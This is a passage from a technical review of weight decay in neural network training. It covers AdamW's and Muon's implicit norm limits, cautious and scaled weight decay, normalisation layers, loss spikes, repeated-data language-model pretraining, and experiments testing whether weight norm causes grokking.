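Adam with an L2 penalty can only stop where ∇L(θ) = −λθ. The same condition holds for gradient descent, so the Euclidean frontier still applies. AdamW stops where m/√v = −λθ. For a weight with a steady non-zero gradient, m/√v is 1 or −1, so the weight can only stop at 1/λ or −1/λ. A weight between these two values can only stop if its gradient is zero.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, turn this into a theorem. If AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained problem:

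minimise L(θ) subject to |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight.

For a convex loss, that point is the constrained minimum. The theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, that the learning rate never rises, and that the learning rates add up to infinity. It also requires v to average over at least as long a period as m, and Xie and Li give a counterexample in which v averages over a shorter period.

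The proof starts from a simpler optimiser that moves every weight by exactly η against the sign sᵢ of its gradient. With decoupled weight decay, the new weight is (1 − ηλ)θᵢ − ηsᵢ. Two facts follow:

1. If |θᵢ| is at most 1/λ, the new absolute value is at most (1 − ηλ)/λ + η, which equals 1/λ. A weight inside the limits therefore stays inside. For a weight outside them, the excess shrinks exponentially.
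2. The step also equals (1 − ηλ)θᵢ + ηλ(−sᵢ/λ), so the weights move a fraction ηλ of the way towards a corner of the permitted box. On a linear approximation, that corner has the lowest loss in the box. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a function over a bounded region.

Xie and Li then show that AdamW's updates, averaged over time, eventually behave in the same way.

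The theorem limits the largest weight but does not rank the exact fits within that limit. At λ = 0.1, every exact fit whose weights are all below 10 satisfies the theorem's conditions. The limit also helps explain why the AdamW networks of Truong and colleagues could generalise at λ = 1 with a squared norm far above what a Euclidean penalty would allow. At that setting, AdamW only keeps each weight below 1, and thousands of small weights can add up to a large squared norm.

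### An example with 101 weights

A commenter in an online discussion of grokking devised an example in which the choice of norm changes the solution. Suppose a linear model has 100 training examples, each with target 1. Each example has one feature of its own and one shared by all the examples, so the model has 101 weights, one per feature.

Solution M memorises by setting the 100 individual weights to 1 and the shared weight to 0. Solution G generalises by setting the shared weight to 1 and the individual weights to 0. Any mixture aM + bG with a + b = 1 also fits the training set exactly. A new example has only the shared feature, and the right answer is still 1.

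| Solution | Squared Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Output on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M/101 + 100G/101 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| M/2 + G/2 | 25.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The squared norm of a mixture is 100a² + b², which is smallest at a = 1/101. The largest weight is the larger of a and b, which is smallest when both are 1/2. Minimising the Euclidean norm therefore gives almost pure G, while minimising the largest weight gives an equal mixture.

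Gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm even without weight decay, because the shared weight's gradient is 100 times as large as each individual weight's. Adam removes this difference in size, so all 101 weights rise together to 1/2.

The commenter first offered this as an explanation of grokking, in which AdamW would quickly reach M/2 + G/2 and weight decay would then slowly move it to the Euclidean minimum. The commenter withdrew the explanation in January 2023. Adam rescales the loss gradient for every weight, so the shared weight resists decay no more strongly than the individual ones, and full-batch AdamW treats them all alike. With random batches of 10 examples, the individual weights did end up smaller, but they were smaller from the start, so there was no late change resembling grokking.

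The equal mixture comes from the equal steps, not from the limit of 1/λ. The commenter used a weight decay of 0.01, which only keeps weights below 100, and M, G and all the mixtures between them satisfy that. The limit matters only above λ = 2, because every exact fit needs some weight of at least 1/2. At λ = 4, for example, all the weights settle at 0.25 and the output on each training example is 0.5.

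The example shows that AdamW does not always favour the exact fit with the smaller Euclidean norm. It can still favour a general rule, since networks trained with AdamW do grok modular addition, and their Euclidean norm falls as they do. But the Euclidean penalty alone does not explain that fall, and an explanation must also take account of AdamW's steps.

### Muon and the largest singular value

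Muon, an optimiser that many developers have adopted since 2025, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix and sets every non-zero singular value of that average to 1, so each step changes the weights equally strongly in all the corresponding singular directions. In practice, Muon approximates this update with a few matrix multiplications.

With decoupled weight decay, Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix (its spectral norm) to 1/λ. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) derives this limit and shows that it depends only on λ. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains the limit using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. As with AdamW, each step moves the weights part of the way towards an extreme point of the permitted region, which for Muon is the set of matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1/λ.

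Suppose a single weight matrix has to match a target with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, and the loss is half the sum of the squared differences. At λ = 0.5, a Euclidean penalty and a spectral limit give different optima:

| Target strength | Euclidean penalty | Spectral limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 |

The Euclidean penalty shrinks every pattern by a third, while the spectral limit affects only the strongest one. In the earlier two-layer network with a Euclidean penalty, the weakest patterns disappeared first. The same increase in λ can therefore remove different parts of the fit under different optimisers.

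*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proves that in problems like this, the limit keeps Muon's loss at or above half the sum of the squared excesses over 1/λ, whatever the starting point or momentum. In the example, this lower bound is 0.5.

The actual limit depends on the implementation. The version of Muon that Apte uses multiplies each update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, this factor is 6.4, so the limit at λ = 0.1 is 64 instead of 10. Without decoupled weight decay there is no limit, and the spectral norm drifts upward during training. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) traces this drift to growth in the lengths of the matrix's rows.

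These results share one calculation. If every update has a norm of at most 1 in some measure, decoupled weight decay eventually brings the weights within 1/λ in the same measure:

| Training method | What weight decay does |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Penalises the squared Euclidean norm |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | Penalises the squared Euclidean norm |
| Steps of fixed Euclidean length, decoupled decay | Limits the Euclidean norm |
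| AdamW | Limits the largest absolute weight |
| Muon with decoupled decay | Limits the largest singular value |

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* adds that a limit of this kind exists for any bounded update, but the weights do not necessarily minimise the loss within that limit.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) describes weight decay without distinguishing between norms. It shows that gradient descent, AdamW and Muon all shrink the squared Euclidean norm by a fixed fraction per step, apart from a bounded term from the loss gradient. This is compatible with the table, because multiplying all the weights by 0.999 reduces every norm. The optimisers differ in how their loss-gradient updates counteract this shrinkage, which determines which weights remain large.

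### Weight decay that leaves the minima in place

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called cautious weight decay, which removes the trade-off between loss and norm. Let u be the update that the optimiser is about to subtract from a weight w. The rule is

w ← w − η(u + λw) if uw ≥ 0

w ← w − ηu if uw < 0.

If u and w have the same sign, subtracting u moves the weight towards zero, and weight decay pushes it further in that direction. If they have opposite signs, subtracting u moves the weight away from zero, and weight decay switches off.

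For a single weight with loss (w − 2)², ordinary weight decay at λ = 0.4 settles at 1.67, with a loss of 0.11. Cautious weight decay settles at 2, because it applies no decay below 2, where the optimiser is increasing the weight. Above 2, decay makes the weight fall faster.

The general argument is short. Under gradient flow, u is the loss gradient g, and the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖g‖² − λ Σ max(gᵢwᵢ, 0).

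Neither term can be positive, so the loss never rises, and it stops falling only where the gradient is zero. So for every λ, the stationary points are those of the original loss. Under ordinary weight decay, the second term is −λ Σ gᵢwᵢ, which can be positive and keep the network away from a minimum. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to Adam and Muon. Like the proofs about the zero-loss set, the result does not establish where a network ends up under cross-entropy once it fits every example.

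After the network reaches a stationary point, where the loss gradient is zero, cautious weight decay can still move it along the set of stationary points. This movement stops at what Chen and colleagues call a local Pareto front, where no other nearby stationary point has every weight at least as small in magnitude. Unlike the front between training loss and weight norm, this one includes only stationary points and is based on the size of each weight separately.

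In the two-weight example, all pairs with w₁ + w₂ = 2 are stationary. From (3, −1), the network can move to (2.5, −0.5), which shrinks both weights, and continue to (2, 0). It stops there because making the first weight smaller would make the second larger. Every pair between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is on the front for the same reason, although only (1, 1) has the smallest Euclidean norm. The starting weights and step size influence which pair the network reaches.

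By the same reasoning, M is on the front, because moving from M towards G shrinks 100 of the 101 weights but enlarges the other. Cautious weight decay can therefore leave a memorising solution in place where a Euclidean penalty would replace it.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule mainly on language models. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, reusing the weight decay that they had tuned for the standard method. The validation losses, measured on text outside the training set, were:

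| Weight decay | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Standard | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| On a random selection of weights, equally many | 2.82 | 2.73 |
| Where the sign of the current gradient matches | 2.75 | 2.74 |

The random selection did worse than no weight decay, so the improvement does not come simply from shrinking fewer weights. In a similar run with 986 million weights, standard AdamW ended with the smallest norm but not the lowest loss. Cautious weight decay ended with a larger norm, and AdamW without decay ended with the largest.

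Apte removes the trade-off by multiplying the usual weight-decay shrinkage per step, ηλ, by η/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the run. Weight decay then fades faster than the loss gradient's influence as the learning rate falls. For gradient descent and Muon, the convergence guarantees then apply to the original loss, provided the sum of the learning rates is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. In a language model with about 932 million weights, this version of Muon took 264,000 steps to reach a validation loss that the standard version reached in 374,000.

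Neither method selects a point on the frontier with a higher loss and a smaller norm, so the slope condition F′(r) = −λ/2 does not describe the solutions they reach.

### Normalisation layers

A normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. BatchNorm does this across a batch, and LayerNorm across the neurons for each example. Doubling the weights that feed directly into such a layer doubles both the inputs and their standard deviation, so the layer's output stays the same. Call these weights u and the rest of the network's weights v. For any positive α,

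L(αu, v) = L(u, v).

A small constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, makes this slightly inexact in practice.

Changing the length of u has no effect on the loss, so the loss gradient is perpendicular to u. The earlier formula λ = −θ·∇L(θ)/‖θ‖², applied to u alone, then gives zero, which means the loss gradient cannot balance a positive weight decay while u has non-zero length. On the frontier, u contributes almost nothing to the norm, because it can shrink arbitrarily close to zero without changing the loss, and the trade-off involves only v.

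The length of u does settle in practice, but for a different reason. A step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, and weight decay makes it shorter again. For a rough estimate under AdamW, suppose each weight's update has a typical size of 1 and successive updates are unrelated. If r is the root mean square of the weights, one step changes r² to about

(1 − 2ηλ)r² + η²

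and the two effects cancel at r = √(η/(2λ)). Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, describe the same dependence. The typical weight quickly settles in proportion to √(η/λ), whatever its starting size. They trained language models of width 512 and found that changing η/λ scaled all the singular values of a weight matrix together and left their relative sizes nearly unchanged.

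On this estimate, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1 give typical weights of about 0.07. The limit of 1/λ from Xie and Li's theorem is 10, over a hundred times larger, so it barely affects most of these weights. The learning rate affects the norm as much as weight decay does, and two networks with different norms may compute equally simple functions.

The length of u still affects training because it determines how far each step turns the weights. Fan and colleagues emphasise the effective learning rate, which depends on the step's length relative to that of the weights. Under AdamW, that ratio is about η/r, or √(2ηλ) using the rough estimate. Raising λ therefore turns the weights faster, even though it doesn't directly affect the function.

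A network's final training loss and weight norm do not determine its test error. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using stochastic gradient descent with λ = 0.01. They used different learning rates for the first 250 epochs, then lowered them all to 0.001. The runs ended with the same training loss and the same Euclidean norm, but those that started with a large learning rate made fewer test errors.

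The networks thus had the same loss and norm but different solutions. BatchNorm may explain part of this, because the shared learning rate and weight decay at the end would bring many weights to the same norm anyway. D'Angelo and colleagues also argue that weight decay keeps the cross-entropy from approaching zero, so the gradients from random batches remain noisy. They conjecture that this noise favours networks whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger image data set, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest near 0.005.

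### Loss spikes and training stability

Shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer can also make training unstable. If the vector of these weights, u, becomes half as long, the same step changes its direction twice as much. The gradient also doubles, and the curvature of the loss with respect to u quadruples. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2.

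Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, use this to calculate a minimum safe length. If the largest curvature is ρ when u has length 1, it is ρ/‖u‖² at other lengths, and stability requires

‖u‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2).

With η = 0.003 and ρ = 100, the minimum is about 0.39. To predict loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss), the largest curvature is replaced with the curvature along the gradient, which determines whether the next step raises the loss.

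Their clearest test used MNIST classifiers with four hidden layers. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.03 made loss spikes more pronounced in networks with BatchNorm or LayerNorm, but not in those without normalisation. In smaller networks with BatchNorm, the spikes coincided with long periods in which the norm of a layer's weights was below the calculated minimum.

A language model with 187 million weights also had more frequent spikes as λ rose from 0 to 0.5 and 1. Transformers are only approximately insensitive to the scale of their weights, so the formula is approximate for them too. When Li and colleagues exempted the feed-forward layers from weight decay, the spikes became less frequent and the training loss was lower. This supports their account of where the instability arises, although the exemption also changes which solution weight decay favours.

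Weight decay can also make training smoother. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. The largest curvature of the loss usually rises to about 2/η in this setting, then fluctuates around that value. Weight decay slowed the rise. In convolutional networks it also damped the fluctuations, and in fully connected ReLU networks a strong enough weight decay made the curvature settle well below 2/η. At η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, it settled near 80 instead of 100.

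The fully connected networks still showed the oscillations and temporary rises in loss typical of training at the stability limit, so low curvature does not mean that a run has settled. This matters when drawing a frontier, because a loss spike at large λ may come from instability. If it does, the final training loss overstates the lowest loss the network can reach at that norm.

### Language models: one pass or many

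Developers usually train language models on so much text that the models see most of it only once. D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced this setting with GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million weights, at weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Even without weight decay, the gap between training loss and loss on new text was close to zero. Because each batch was new to the model, there was no overfitting for weight decay to reduce.

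Runs with a weight decay λ of 0.1 or 0.3 still ended with a lower training loss than runs without weight decay. If the runs had reached their optima, a larger λ could only have raised the training loss, so they must have stopped short of the frontier. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the effective learning rate. They trained a model without weight decay, adjusting its learning rate at every step so that η/‖θ‖ matched a run with weight decay, and the two loss curves coincided.

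The match held only with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many developers use to save time and memory, the adjusted runs diverged. In a separate test at a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged late in training, while runs with weight decay stayed stable. In single-pass training, then, weight decay speeds up optimisation and keeps it numerically stable, and neither benefit depends on choosing between solutions that fit the training data exactly.

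That choice matters again when the model sees the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing time. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes made the loss on new text rise, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each size:

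| Weights in the model | Best weight decay | Learning rate | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

The larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, validation loss fell steadily with model size, from about 3.8 for the smallest model to 3.5 for the largest on the fitted curve. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to a limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Averaging the logits of many 300-million-weight models gave a lower estimated limit of 3.34. That estimate fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more passes over the data with less weight decay, so the best settings for a single model are not the best for a model in an ensemble.

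*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares single-pass training with training on repeated data. Strong weight decay raised the loss at every computing budget in single-pass training, but when the data repeated, it cut the fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70 per cent. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best loss on repeated data also depends on batch size and, when input and output share a table of token representations, on whether weight decay is applied to that table. A value of λ that works in one study may therefore not work in another.

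These results contradict D'Angelo and colleagues' broader conclusion that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, but are consistent with their measurements on single-pass training. Kim and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, so a faster effective learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. Because they used AdamW, however, the benefit is not evidence that the models moved along a Euclidean frontier.

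### Checking a training setup

The following checks show whether a plot of training loss against squared Euclidean norm can predict what weight decay will do in a given network:

1. Read the optimiser's update rule. The plot applies directly to gradient descent and to Adam with an L2 penalty, provided training reaches a minimum. For AdamW and Muon with decoupled weight decay, treat it as a description of the trained networks and not as a prediction.
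2. Compare the largest weight under AdamW, or the largest singular value under Muon, with the limit that λ sets. Include any factor by which the software multiplies the updates. If all the values are far below the limit, it is not what separates one solution from another.
3. Multiply one layer's weights by 0.9, leave everything else alone, and measure the training loss again. If the loss hardly changes, leave that layer out of the norm, or rescale it to a fixed length in every network before comparing them.
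4. Find out which weights the software shrinks. Many programs exempt biases and normalisation parameters, and a norm that includes them mixes weights under pressure with weights under none.
5. Look for a mask or a schedule on the weight decay. With cautious or scaled weight decay, the final loss does not reveal a trade-off against λ.
6. Repeat one run with a different learning rate and the same λ, and train both until the norm stops changing. Under gradient descent, two runs that reach the same minimum have the same norm. If the norm rises with the square root of the learning rate instead, it mainly reflects the optimiser's settings.
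7. Under AdamW, average m/√v over many steps late in training and compare it with −λθ. The two agree if the weights have stopped drifting. This replaces the earlier comparison of ∇L(θ) with −λθ.
8. Count the passes over the data and measure the gap between training and validation loss. If the gap is close to zero, weight decay is not choosing between memorising and generalising, and a change in loss more probably comes from faster or more stable optimisation.

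If a network fails the first check, the most direct remedy is to retrain a small version of it with an L2 penalty instead of decoupled weight decay. λ will need a new sweep, because the same value has a different effect under each method. If both versions learn the same solution at each dataset size, the Euclidean frontier is a reasonable guide to that task, even though the original optimiser does not minimise the Euclidean norm.

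## Testing whether weight norm decides the outcome

Once it is clear which norm training reduces, the next question is whether the reduction makes the network generalise. A curve of falling norm cannot answer it, because weight decay pulls the norm down during a run whatever else changes. Three claims about the norm are easy to confuse, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
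|---|---|---|
| The norm is lower after a network generalises than before | Record the norm in ordinary runs | The norm is the same or higher afterwards |
| A network cannot generalise late unless its norm falls | Remove weight decay, or hold the norm constant | The network generalises anyway |
| Changing the norm changes which solution the network learns, or when | Set the norm by hand and keep everything else the same | The same solution appears at the same time at every norm |

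### Norms at the moment of generalisation

With weight decay on, the norm usually falls. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, 14 of 20 runs had a clear delay between memorising and generalising, and in all 14 the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The norm at memorisation had almost no correlation with the time to generalise (rank correlation 0.06), but runs whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. Stronger weight decay could separately make the norm fall faster and the network generalise sooner, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

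Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, looked for a norm at which networks start to generalise. They trained networks on addition modulo 97 and recorded the root mean square of the weights every 2,000 steps. Five of the networks had a width of 512. Some used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the values when test accuracy reached 99 per cent were:

| Network | Optimiser and λ | Delay in steps | Root mean square weight |
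|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, GELU | SGD, 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| Four layers, GELU | SGD, 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| Four layers, ReLU | SGD, 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer | AdamW, 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer | AdamW, 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

The mean is 0.0219 with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Manir and Rupa conclude that the network's width sets a threshold norm and that the activation function only affects how fast the network reaches it. They point out that ReLU took 6.9 times as long as GELU to reach nearly the same value, but those runs used different weight decay. With λ = 0.0005 for both, ReLU took 3.3 times as long.

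Each row comes from a single seed, which is a serious weakness because the delay had a standard deviation of almost 90,000 steps when the ReLU configuration was run with five seeds in another experiment. The measurements also suggest a shared threshold only if the norm is averaged over weights. Based on the reported layer sizes, the transformer has about 3.25 million weights and the four-layer network about 1.15 million, so their Euclidean norms at generalisation were very different, at roughly 46 for the transformer (λ = 1) and 25 for the network (λ = 0.0005).

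*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), from the group that proposed the logarithmic delay formula, reports experiments on a network with one hidden layer, using 12 to 16 seeds. On addition modulo 59 with λ = 1, the Euclidean norm when test accuracy reached 90 per cent stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share rose from 30 to 65 per cent of the addition table. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalise sevenfold but left the norm at about 49. But the norm did depend on the weight decay and the task. It was about 63 at λ = 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus rose from 29 to 97.

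A norm can therefore be a reliable marker within one training setup and useless across setups. Earlier attempts to predict test error from norms had the same problem. Nagarajan and Kolter found in 2019 that the norms in several well-known bounds on test error grow with the size of the training set, so the bounds get worse while test error improves. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, also from 2019, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 candidate predictors. Many of the norm-based predictors did poorly, and some correlated negatively with generalisation. These studies show that a small norm does not guarantee good generalisation, but they provide little evidence about which of two solutions weight decay favours in a single network, because they compared networks trained with different settings.

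### Networks that generalise while their norm rises

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest counterexamples to the claim that the norm has to fall. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The test loss fell long after the training loss did, even though the norm increased during training.

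This example also has a weakness. The training set contained 90 per cent of the 529 questions, which left only about 53 for the test. For most of those, the training set included the same sum in the opposite order, so a network that had only learned to ignore the order could answer about 86 per cent of the test questions correctly.

Their main example avoids the problem. The inputs are random vectors x, and the target is ½(β·x)² for a fixed vector β. The network averages the outputs of its hidden neurons and multiplies the average by a constant α:

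f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The target is purely quadratic, but the neurons also have a linear part. At the starting weights, the network fits linear functions much more easily than quadratic ones. Gradient descent therefore first fits the training examples with a largely linear function, which is wrong on new inputs, so the test loss rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weight vectors begin to line up with β, the linear part averages out, and the test loss falls. The norm rises as this happens, again with no weight decay.

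Boursier and colleagues said they knew of no delayed generalisation in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' network is a clearer counterexample than the molecule experiment, but it does not contradict Boursier and colleagues' theorem. Under squared error, gradient descent without weight decay stops when the training loss is exactly zero, so the late change in the network must come from the small loss that remains after the early drop.

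The constant α controls the delay. A large α keeps the network in the lazy regime, because tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training set. With a small α, the weights must move much further, and the network learns features from the start. Kumar and colleagues lowered α without changing the starting weights, and this removed the delay on MNIST, in a network trained to imitate another network, and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They conclude that a large starting norm causes grokking only because it makes the network lazy.

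That conclusion depends partly on how weight size is measured. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the output by α has the same effect as multiplying every weight by √α. Under gradient flow, the two networks then follow equivalent paths at different speeds. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that the result in their own two-layer network depended on α times the square of the starting weight scale. Their experiments show that the raw norm ‖θ‖ does not decide the outcome, but they do not rule out that the size of the weights relative to the required outputs matters.

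A later experiment also gives reason to doubt how sharp the change from lazy to rich training is. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using the network's last hidden layer. On modular addition, the composition of permutations and a parity task, between 5 and 50 per cent of the total improvement in this separability on test inputs happened before test accuracy began to rise. The features were changing slowly all along, while the output layer fitted the training examples faster.

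Other reports of a rising norm vary in what they can show:

- **Film reviews and digits.** Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, found delayed generalisation on IMDb and MNIST outside the range of norms that earlier work would predict, including runs without weight decay in which the norm increased. Golechha concludes that norm is a correlate of generalisation and not its cause.
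- **A gain and then a loss of accuracy.** In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a fully connected network without weight decay generalised late and afterwards lost its test accuracy. Its norm rose continuously through both changes. With λ = 0.01, the norm fell or levelled off and test accuracy stayed at its peak.
- **Modular arithmetic with a teacher.** The students of Singh and colleagues learned from a network that already knew the rule. Without that teacher, Adam with no weight decay did not generalise within 15,000 iterations on 30 per cent of the table, while AdamW with λ = 1 did.

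The second case is awkward for any simple use of the norm curve, since the same steady rise accompanied opposite changes in accuracy.

Penalties on quantities other than weight norm can also produce grokking. According to Truong and colleagues, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau showed this in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* by regularising towards sparse or low-rank weights. In some cases, they produced grokking with extra layers and no explicit regularisation. Truong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo in which a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network of the same norm, so norm alone does not determine how soon a network learns the rule.

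### Why removing weight decay can stop learning

Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, which seems to show that they needed a smaller norm. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues offer a different reason in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). Under cross-entropy, a network that already fits every example keeps scaling up its weights, and eventually its logits get too large for the computer's arithmetic.

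Most training uses 32-bit numbers, and at that precision 1 + exp(−17) rounds to 1. In a classifier with two classes, the computed loss on an example is therefore exactly zero once the correct logit is about 17 higher than the other. The gradient that would raise the correct logit is also zero, so a run can stall even though it could have continued in exact arithmetic.

Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly serves to prevent these rounding errors and counteract the scaling. They contrast it with a method that avoids most of the delay by removing the part of the gradient that points along the weights. For small steps, the remaining gradient leaves the norm almost constant, so this result is also evidence that the norm does not have to fall. A failure to generalise at λ = 0 is therefore weak evidence about the norm unless the experimenter has ruled out rounding errors.

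In some settings, a falling weight norm does seem to fully explain late generalisation. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an MNIST experiment with cross-entropy, 200 training images and starting weights 100 times the usual size. It attributes the late generalisation entirely to the decrease in norm, but adds that a change in norm is not always necessary. Chou and colleagues give a reason not to extend such results to modular addition. In a similar MNIST experiment, they found that the features got worse before test accuracy rose. The delay disappeared when they used ordinary starting weights and the full training set, but they changed both at once, so it is not clear which of the two original conditions was responsible.

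### Margin growth without weight decay

Defenders of the norm account can reply that the raw weight norm is the wrong quantity to measure under cross-entropy. Gradient descent can increase the normalised margin, which is the margin after the weights are rescaled to unit norm, while the raw norm grows.

Take a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and one training example, the input (1, 1), which belongs to the positive class. The loss is exp(−(w₁ + w₂)). Gradient flow without weight decay raises both weights at the same rate, so their difference never changes. Starting from (3, −1), the run goes as follows:

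| Time | Weights | Norm | Normalised margin | Output on the new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 3.2 | 0.63 | −1 |
| 24 | (4.0, 0.0) | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | (5.8, 1.8) | 6.1 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | (9.3, 5.3) | 10.6 | 1.36 | 5.3 |

If the new input also belongs to the positive class, the classifier misclassifies it until time 24, even though it classifies the training example correctly from the start. The weight norm rises throughout. The normalised margin approaches its maximum, √2, very slowly because the weights grow only with the logarithm of time.

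Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the largest-margin direction whenever some linear classifier fits the data. Lyu and Li (2019) extended this to networks whose outputs scale as a power of the weights. They showed that a smoothed version of the normalised margin keeps increasing once the training loss is low enough.

In these networks the norm has to rise. Let qᵢ be the gap between the correct and the wrong logit on training example i, and suppose it scales as the k-th power of the weights. Increasing every weight by a small fraction δ then increases qᵢ by the fraction kδ, which means θ·∇qᵢ = kqᵢ. Under gradient flow on the average of exp(−qᵢ) over n examples, the squared norm changes at the rate

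d‖θ‖²/dt = (2k/n) Σ qᵢ exp(−qᵢ)

Every term is positive once the network fits all its examples, so the norm should rise under cross-entropy without weight decay. The rise is therefore not evidence that the network is moving towards a more efficient solution rather than merely scaling up its weights.

The margin reply predicts that the normalised margin rises during late generalisation, so a run in which test accuracy improved while the normalised margin fell would count against it. It also predicts that a generalising solution needs less norm than a memorising one when both are scaled to the same logits. It does not predict a long delay before generalisation, since the margin can grow without changing any test answers. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, describes a study by Das and colleagues of a linear classifier with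 a bias term. The weights quickly approached the largest-margin direction, and the bias followed slowly. Test accuracy usually showed no delay, except when many test examples lay close to the boundary between the classes.

The reply also fails for squared error, which both of Kumar and colleagues' counterexamples use. With squared error, the outputs have to match fixed targets, so a network cannot lower its loss by scaling up all its weights. If the norm still rises when the training loss is already low, the later solution produces nearly the same training outputs with larger weights, which makes it less efficient than the earlier one by Varma and colleagues' measure.

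The narrower claim that weight decay favours the generalising solution over the early fit could still be true. That solution may have a version with a smaller weight norm that gradient descent never reaches without weight decay. The norm curve from a run without weight decay can't show whether such a version exists or whether weight decay would favour it.

Varma and colleagues also hold that weight decay is only one of several pressures on a network. This is surely true, but the theory can't be refuted if the other pressures are named only after a surprising result. To test it, an experimenter has to name the pressure beforehand and say which solution it favours. Dropout and the noise of random batches are candidates, and an experimenter can switch both off. Kumar and colleagues' runs with plain gradient descent and no weight decay exclude both.

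### Holding the norm in place

The most direct test of a causal role is to set the norm by hand. In their main experiment, Truong and colleagues trained the one-hidden-layer network on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 59, with AdamW at λ = 1. From some step after memorisation onwards, they rescaled all the weight matrices after every update to keep the total norm at a chosen value. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights, training set and history up to that step. The natural norm at generalisation was 54.6, and they tried 85, 100, 115 and 130 per cent of it with 16 seeds each. The median number of steps to generalisation was:

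| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

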